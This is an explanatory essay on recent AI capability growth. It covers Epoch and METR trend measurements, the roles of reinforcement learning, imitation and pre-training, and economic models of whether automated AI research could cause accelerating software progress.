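The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI took the record score at each date between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards, which Epoch describes as a 90% acceleration. When Epoch refitted the lines to resampled data, the later rate ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one.

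The research organisation METR measures something easier to picture. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. If a model has a *time horizon* of one hour, it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) then revised its set of tasks and got shorter doubling times for recent years:

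| Period and set of tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original tasks | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17 times |

The last two rows cover the same period, so the choice of tasks alone changed the estimated yearly growth from tenfold to seventeenfold. Other choices seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out that stronger people had done METR's harder tasks, which would distort the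 doubling time as well.

By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. For example, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

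That is roughly the pattern you would expect if reinforcement learning with checkable answers had driven the gains. It is also a reason not to treat a model's time horizon as a measure of its general ability at work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google, models can complete only much shorter tasks than the benchmark trend implies, and that the gap is widening.

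### Did reasoning models cause the break?

Epoch's break comes five months before o1-preview, and the upper end of its 90% interval, 19 August 2024, is also too early. A cause can't come after its effect, so this looks like a serious problem for anyone who credits reasoning models. The records around that date show what the fitted lines are responding to:

| Model | Release | Score | Rise over previous record |
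|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | 4.0 |
| o1-mini (same day as o1-preview) | September 2024 | 136.4 | 4.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 5.9 |

The record on the index hardly moved for a year after GPT-4, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that no later model has led for as long. The record then rose by five points within seven weeks in the spring of 2024, before any reasoning model existed, so part of the acceleration is a recovery from a slow year. The largest step since GPT-4 is still o1's, and the September models' step is only just the second largest.

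The method also biases the break towards an early date, because its two lines have to meet and so can't show a sudden jump. If reasoning models brought a sudden rise in late 2024, the best fit would start the steeper line some months earlier to compensate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed this restriction. It tried eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability and scored each curve by how well it predicted later models that hadn't been used to fit it. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

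The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't targeted this set-up with reinforcement learning, so the result fits the idea that the gains appeared where developers trained for them. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

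The time horizons give less support to the idea of a sudden jump. On METR's original tasks, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, had a horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview and 39 for o1. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring horizons of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

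As Epoch notes, the division into reasoning and other models also combines several changes. Developers did more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and used more computing power for each answer. The effects can be partly separated in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, because users could switch its long reasoning on or off. Anthropic reported that it scored 23% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with long reasoning off and 61% with it on. The parameters were the same both times, so most of the 61% depended on reasoning at length. But a model has to learn how to use 20,000 words of reasoning productively, and reinforcement learning is one way to teach it, so the improvement can't be divided cleanly between reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

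Progress can also speed up for reasons other than online reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, on the company's own version of the Epoch index. Anthropic was already training reasoning models by then, and METR attributes most of this second acceleration to AI systems' help with research. The estimate is hard to check from outside because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster.

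### GPT-4.5, a bet on text prediction

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model so far and as a step forward in pre-training. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put the increase in pre-training compute over GPT-4 at roughly tenfold. The model answered directly, without long reasoning, and its later training was of the older kind. It therefore shows approximately what more text prediction alone could buy at that time. OpenAI compared it with its predecessor and with o3-mini, a much smaller reasoning model:

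| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 31% | 38% | 61% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38% | 63% | 15% |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o everywhere and scored four times as high in mathematics, so text prediction was still producing gains. But the small reasoning model easily beat GPT-4.5 on tasks where a program can check the answer. GPT-4.5 did better on factual questions, because a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4.5 scored 137.2, about 7 points above the latest GPT-4o and 5 below o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run. OpenAI charged 30 times as much for input text as it did with GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its developer service within months.

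OpenAI's later disclosures suggest that GPT-4.5 was an exception during a long pause in pre-training progress. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of the perplexity of its base models, which is essentially their pre-training loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reads the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite their being almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 did better than both and about as well as GPT-5.5. Base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

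GPT-4 scored 125.8 on Epoch's index and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, a gain of 26 points over a period when OpenAI's base models became little better at predicting text. GPT-5.2 also beat GPT-4.5 by 15 points, even though its base model was apparently weaker. If the graph is right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from post-training and longer reasoning.

The graph may not be quite right. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the measure, and the test used a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's flat stretch is an artefact, while Mowshowitz doubts it. Base models could also have improved without a change in loss, since one that predicts equally well but costs less to run lets a developer afford far more reinforcement learning.

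### Reinforcement learning from a fixed base

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., January 2025) reports a cleaner test. DeepSeek applied online reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without giving it worked examples of reasoning to imitate. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers in mathematics and programming, and for putting its reasoning in the right place. During training, the model, named R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, and it reached 86.7% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no one told it to write more, and it began to go back and correct itself.

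DeepSeek later estimated that this training took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or roughly eight days on 512 GPUs, compared with 2.66 million GPU-hours for pre-training. With about 4% as many GPU-hours and no new human demonstrations, reinforcement learning more than quadrupled the score. This is one of the field's closest examples of fast growth within a single training run.

The improvement depended partly on the base model, though, which had already learned algebra, programming and what careful working looks like from text prediction. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Zichen Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote self-corrections before any reinforcement learning. It also found that some of the improvement in similar experiments came from the model learning to answer in the expected format, which raises scores quickly but only once. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the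 web pages in its pre-training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model had probably imitated other companies' systems to some extent.

The gain was also narrower than it looks from the competition score. R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek used additional rounds of imitation to build the released model, R1. On METR's tasks, the original DeepSeek-V3's time horizon was 18 minutes and R1's was 27 minutes. That increase equals about four months' progress at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, and the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

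### Imitation spreads the gain

The DeepSeek team then asked whether a smaller model should learn to reason by trial and error or by copying R1. They started both versions from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. One went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The other went through ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had written:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
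|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| 32B, imitation of R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 itself | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The model trained to imitate R1 scored higher on every test than the one trained with reinforcement learning, and came within about ten points of R1 itself. A small model rarely finds good solutions to hard problems on its own, so reinforcement learning has few to reward, whereas the text R1 generated already contained them.

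Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) later compared computing time as well as scores, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. *On-policy distillation*, in which the small model writes its own answers and learns to match a stronger model's probabilities for every token, raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours. Because the small model learns from situations it actually reaches, this method also avoids much of the compounding error of ordinary behaviour cloning.

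A language model can improve substantially by copying a small number of examples from another model. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by one of Google's reasoning models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors and roughly doubled the model's AIME score, to over 50%.

Once one developer has achieved a gain with reinforcement learning, others can acquire much of it by imitation in days or hours, if they can see the model's outputs. The same developer can also use imitation for its next model, by training it on the old model's reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore spreads abilities much faster, but it does much less to improve the best model in the world, which has no stronger model to copy.

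Two years earlier, training models to imitate stronger ones had seemed unlikely to make them much more capable. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the imitators showed almost no improvement on tests of knowledge and problem-solving, and more imitation data didn't help. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on a set of factual questions fell from 20% to 15%. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not the knowledge behind it.

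The 2023 study partly explains the later successes. Broad imitation of ChatGPT failed, but when Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT's answers to questions of the same type as the test, their model's score rose to 27%, close to ChatGPT's own 31%. The R1 imitators were also trained narrowly, mostly on mathematics, programming and science, and were tested mostly on those subjects. They copied R1's working as well as its conclusions, and they started from base models that already knew a great deal of mathematics. A model can learn a procedure from examples if it already understands each step, but examples of good style won't teach it facts it lacks.

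### New abilities, or more reliable ones?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, its gains should run out once those abilities are reliable, and further progress would require a better base model. If it can build new abilities, training on harder problems could continue to improve the model.

Yang Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University argued for the first view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They counted how many problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, a measure called *pass@k*. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and after reinforcement learning it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one attempt at each problem, training raises the average success rate from 15.5%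 to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model averages 96% and the trained model 50%.

In mathematics, programming and questions about images, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had a few attempts at a problem, but the base models solved more when each had dozens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Models trained to imitate a stronger teacher (distillation), however, solved problems that their base models couldn't solve in any number of attempts.

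Other findings also suggest that reinforcement learning draws out abilities a model already has. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) trained one Qwen model with random rewards, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. However, random rewards failed on models from other families. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) nearly matched a version of a base model trained by reinforcement learning without any further training. It sampled from the base model in a way that favours complete answers the model rates as highly probable, which used much more computation per answer. This is the sharpening that Huang and colleagues described, done at run time.

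Critics first objected that pass@k overstates the base model's ability because it counts lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 1,024 times would find the right one about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had another model check the reasoning as well as the answer, and found the trained model ahead at every number of attempts. This weakens the AIME result more than the programming results, because a lucky guess rarely passes a set of tests. The Tsinghua team had also read the reasoning behind some of the base model's rare successes and found valid solutions to most of those problems.

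A second group of researchers replied that the training runs had been too short or too narrow. For *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model regularly solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and in mathematics, where it was already strong, pass@k sometimes did not improve. The starting model had itself been distilled from R1, so this too was reinforcement learning on top of imitation.

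To be sure what their model knew, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) made up a set of functions that rearrange strings of letters and taught the model what each one does. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for predicting the result of applying two functions in a row. The model learned a general skill of combining functions it knew, and could handle longer chains than it had practised. A version that imitated its own correct answers to the same problems could not, and neither could one that practised only single functions.

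These results conflict less than their titles suggest. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of a small model's training data, starting with pre-training. Reinforcement learning extended what the model could solve in many attempts when the problems were slightly too hard for it. It improved only reliability on problems that pre-training had already covered, and it couldn't build on a kind of material that was almost absent from pre-training. Chaudhry's 2026 counting experiments, in which GRPO clearly beat self-training, don't settle whether reinforcement learning adds new skills or makes existing ones more reliable, because either would raise accuracy on new problems. On the present evidence, reinforcement learning can add abilities by combining or extending those of the base model, but most published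 runs have mainly improved reliability.

However, greater reliability alone can look like rapid progress. Because errors compound over long tasks, a model that learned nothing new but made a tenth as many fatal mistakes per step would have about ten times the horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, with reasoning and tool use also contributing. The rapid growth in METR's measure since 2024 is therefore compatible with the Tsinghua team's view. Horizons can keep growing as long as the error rate keeps falling, but a model will still fail any task that requires an idea it can't produce, however short the task is.

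### What a reward costs

Ord has argued that reinforcement learning is a very expensive way to learn. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compares how much information each method can give a model. In text prediction, every token is a lesson, worth perhaps three bits. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model may write for thousands of tokens before it learns one thing. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries

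$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. This is at most one bit, when the model succeeds half the time, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, one bit at the end comes to 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in text prediction. Ord's own range is from 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training, and the figure gets worse as tasks get longer.

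Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) found in *LoRA Without Regret* that reinforcement learning worked as well when it could change only a very small set of extra parameters as when it could change every parameter. This supports the premise that reinforcement learning gives a model little information to store. With supervised learning on large datasets, training only the extra parameters worked less well than training all of them.

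But some bits are more useful than others. Most of the information in a page of text reflects which of several equally good words the author chose, while a reward indicates whether the model's own attempt, mistakes included, solved the problem. R1-Zero's score more than quadrupled over eight days of training, even though that training gave it very few bits. Ord's argument is therefore best taken as a warning about breadth, since reinforcement learning can make a model much better at using what it knows but is far too slow a way to teach it a new field from nothing.

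Ord's second essay on the subject, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), uses OpenAI's graphs of o1's score on mathematics problems against the compute used for training and for answering. By Ord's reading, 100 times as much compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while the same improvement through training took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. He estimates that developers would have to multiply total reinforcement learning compute by about a million to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next.

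Developers could at first scale up reinforcement learning by such multiples because they were starting from so little. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, ten times more of it raises total compute by 9%. If the two take equal amounts, ten times more multiplies the total by 5.5. In its notes, Epoch AI puts reinforcement learning at about 10% of pre-training compute for o3, from April 2025, and at somewhere between 10% and 100% for Grok 4, three months later. The rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 may therefore have come partly from a one-time chance to scale up reinforcement learning with little extra total compute. If so, progress should have slowed by now. The November 2026 measurements don't show a slowdown on checkable tasks, although better base models and AI help with research may have hidden one.

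Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) at Meta examined the shape of the curve in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. The pass rate $R$ on new mathematics problems followed an S-shaped curve in compute $C$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the pass rate rises. A model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and a $B$ of 1 reaches 40% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 52% with four times as much compute and 57.6% with sixteen times as much. Unlimited compute would add only another 2.4 points. The team used the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run to predict its final result quite accurately.

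The reinforcement learning curve flattens much sooner than a pre-training power law, which also has diminishing returns. Many refinements to the training recipe changed only how fast the model approached the curve's ceiling, but some choices, such as the form of the loss and the numerical precision of one layer, changed the ceiling itself. Allowing longer answers raised it but slowed early progress. A larger base model also raised it, passing the smaller model's ceiling with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Every run used a fixed set of problems, on which a model can't score above 100%. For further gains, a developer has to use a better base model or harder problems, and the published curves don't show how quickly anyone can supply either.

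## Could AI research done by imitation-trained systems cause a fast takeoff?

Systems trained only by imitation could speed up AI research a great deal, because many fast copies of a competent researcher would be useful however the researcher was trained. It is much less certain that the speed-up would feed on itself. Published estimates disagree about whether this feedback is strong enough to make progress accelerate, and it would probably be weaker for imitators because human data is limited.

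### A research loop without rewards

Suppose a developer has a language model that faithfully imitates how AI researchers write code, plan experiments and interpret results. One copy of the model proposes a change to the training method. It writes the code, trains one small network with the change and another without it, and compares their losses. If the change helps, the developer uses it to train the next large model, which again learns only by predicting text. The new model reaches the same ability with less computing power, so the developer can run more copies to look for further changes.

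This loop never rewards a policy for its own attempts. Its trial and error selects between training methods and doesn't change the researcher model's parameters. The loop also doesn't need an imitator that outperforms its demonstrators, since the gain comes from running many imitators at high speed.

Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips used for training can afterwards run many copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, estimates that they could run hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second. Within a few years, that number could reach many millions. But the first systems able to do AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do only as much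 as a few thousand people.

Imitating a researcher faithfully is also hard, because published work leaves out most failed experiments. A system trained on this work might learn to write a convincing research plan without learning which plans are worth a month of computing time.

### When would the loop accelerate?

A feedback loop can continue without speeding up. According to Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, progress accelerates only if each doubling of the inputs takes less time than the previous one, even though it adds twice as much. In AI research, better software lets the same chips run more AI systems doing research, but each improvement takes more work to find because the easiest ones are found first.

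Eth and Davidson illustrate this with one AI researcher who writes a paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes them three months if it requires six papers, or a month and a half if it requires three. Progress therefore speeds up if each doubling requires less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it requires more.

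They measure this with a number $r$, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If $S$ is the level of software and $E$ is the total effort, the model for a fixed stock of chips is

$$S \propto E^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} \propto S$$

The second formula says that the daily research effort is proportional to the level of software, because better software means more copies. Each doubling of software takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the previous one, but the effort arrives twice as fast. The time $T$ for each doubling therefore changes by the factor

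$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

If the first doubling takes one month, the model gives these results:

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to improve software 32-fold | Time to improve it 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 9.9 months | 53 months |
| 1 | The same | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |
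| 3 | 0.63 times | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

When $r$ is 1.2, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the formula gives infinite progress after about nine months. Real software would hit physical limits first, but nobody knows how far away they are. When $r$ is 0.7, the loop slows down from the start but still improves software about 30-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this to a year of present-day progress from chips, spending and software combined.

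*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) uses a stricter term than recursive self-improvement, *self-sustaining acceleration*, which means that AI systems are enough to make progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Fully automating AI research isn't sufficient for this, although Cunningham and colleagues point out that people often treat it as if it were. In the row for 0.7, AI systems do all the research, but progress slows.

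### What changes at the limit of human data

If an imitator has already learned everything it can from the record of human work, better software can still reduce the compute needed to train and run each copy, but it no longer makes the copies more capable.

This would not stop the acceleration in the example with papers, because the researchers in it also become only more numerous, not more able. But extra copies may be worth less and less. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI note in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world. Even an unlimited number of excellent researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

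The model can include this effect with one more number. Suppose that doubling the level of software multiplies useful research by $2^{\varphi}$ instead of 2. If $\varphi$ is 0.5, for example, four times as many copies do only twice as much useful work. The time for each doubling then changes by the factor

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = 2^{1/r-\varphi}$$

and progress accelerates only if $r\varphi$ is greater than 1. With an $r$ of 1.2, the acceleration disappears once $\varphi$ falls below 0.83. If it falls to 0.5, each doubling takes 26% longer than the last. A loop that was accelerating while its researchers were still improving could therefore start to slow down when they reached the limit of human data, even if the supply of new ideas hadn't changed.

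The limit might also reduce $r$. Eth and Davidson count gains in ability as well as efficiency, and think that including ability could double their estimate of $r$. An imitator that had stopped gaining ability would lose that increase.

Experiments could make the limit less strict, because they produce information that no human has written down. The developer could add the copies' tested findings to the next model's training data. That model would then know more about AI than the human record contains. This knowledge would grow only as fast as the copies could run experiments, and knowing more results wouldn't necessarily make a model better at choosing what to test.

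Fast research is also not enough for a fast takeoff. If every copy stays at about human level, the loop produces a huge, very fast research organisation, which might be powerful even though no single system in it is superhuman. To build a superhuman system, the copies would have to find a way to train AI that doesn't depend on human demonstrations.

### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate $r$, researchers compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. For language models, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The price of running a model of a given ability fell faster, halving about every 3.6 months, but that drop also reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson estimate that software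 efficiency doubles every six months.

They also collected central estimates of $r$ for several kinds of software:

| Field | Estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The estimates vary widely between rows, and each is very uncertain. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, so even the field with the most relevant data could be above or below 1. The roughest estimate, in the last row, is a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

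Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips stops growing, because past improvements came while researchers' computing power was growing rapidly.

Ho and Whitfill made new estimates using the number of published papers as a measure of effort. The central values were above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, again with wide ranges. But paper counts are a poor measure of effort. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to work on computer vision, and a count of language papers misses that work.

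They therefore also tried a measure based on one company. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models in general grew about threefold. In continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill give compute about two-thirds of the weight, because it takes up about two-thirds of research spending. On these figures,

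$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67\times 1.3 + 0.33\times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

This estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and a small change to any input would move it to the other side. The measure also leaves out academic research that OpenAI benefited from. Academic effort probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise the estimate.

### Can more researchers make up for a lack of chips?

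AI research requires compute for experiments, and adding researchers doesn't add compute. If compute makes up two-thirds of the research input and stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers increases total input by only $2^{1/3}$, or 26%. In the formula above, $\varphi$ is then one-third, so $r$ would have to be greater than 3 for progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill point out that this correction puts all their estimates below the threshold.

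Their calculation assumes that extra researchers can always partly make up for missing chips. If the two can't replace each other so easily, there is a maximum speed. Economists often represent this with the formula

$$F = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $F$ is the pace of research, $L$ is the amount of thinking, $K$ is the compute for experiments, and a negative $\rho$ means that each input needs the other. If both start at 1 and $L$ becomes infinite, the pace rises to $2^{-1/\rho}$. That is only 2 when $\rho$ is −1, but 32 when it is −0.2. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson gives a similar limit of about 30 for a $\rho$ of −0.2, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. He also quotes Epoch AI's remark that it knew of no good estimate of this parameter.

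A compute bottleneck that limits the speed-up to a factor of 30 could prevent a lasting acceleration and still allow several years of software progress in one. Suppose software now doubles every six months, and adding many AI researchers cuts this to six days. If the number of chips is fixed, the research effort can't grow any further, so if $r$ is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as long as the last. Six doublings, or a 64-fold improvement, would take eight months instead of three years, and the seventh alone would take more than six months.

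In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson called the need for large experiments the strongest objection to very fast software progress, but not a decisive one. AI systems doing research could check each experiment for bugs before running it, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and study the results for far longer than people have time to. They could also concentrate on better prompts and tools, which need little compute to test. Some results also carry over from small experiments to large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

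Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments of a given size each year. This helps less if the important questions concern the largest models, because those models grow as software becomes more efficient.

Training time causes a similar delay, since a new generation can take months to train. Davidson suggests using some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. If researchers improved training efficiency 10,000-fold, the developer could train for one month instead of three and still have an effective gain of about 3,300-fold. This works well when improvements are already arriving very quickly, but it doesn't help much to start the feedback loop when they are slow.

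Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combined their uncertainty about these questions in a simulation. They assumed that automating AI research would at first speed up software progress between 2-fold and 32-fold, that the loop had a 60% chance of accelerating, and that software could become between a million and $10^{16}$ times as efficient before it reached its limits. These were the resulting probabilities:

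| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

These probabilities depend heavily on the input ranges, and the simulation assumes that AI systems can already do all of AI research. Davidson and Houlden also assume that the amount of thinking is proportional to the level of software, which may not hold if human data is a limit. The probabilities should be lower for a loop that used imitation alone.

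### Where did past improvements come from?

If past software progress came mostly from growing compute or better data, researchers with fixed chips and a fixed stock of human text would have fewer improvements left to find. Recent work provides some support for this.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, they tested important innovations from the period separately and could account for a gain of less than 10-fold. From other studies, they estimated that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another 10-fold. Together, these leave a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

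Much of the rest came from innovations that help more as models get larger. The main ones were the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, and Hoffmann's finding about how to balance model size and data. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that growing compute may be driving some of the apparent algorithmic progress.

Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times as large at the scale of 2025 models as at the scale of 2018 models. Epoch's method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms between those years even if nobody had changed the transformer. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips couldn't repeat that kind of gain, because they couldn't move to a larger scale.

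By Byrnes's estimate, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, add up to less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. He checked this against nanochat, a small model that Karpathy built to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, which is a 600-fold improvement in seven years. Byrnes suggests that it might break down like this:

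| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code better suited to the hardware | 2.5 |

Byrnes has never trained a language model and calls the split only plausible. If it is roughly right, data helped more than algorithms did. This matters for the loop because some data improvements come from paying human experts, who don't work faster when a developer runs more copies of a model. AI systems can select and rewrite existing text, but an imitator at the human limit has less to gain from that.

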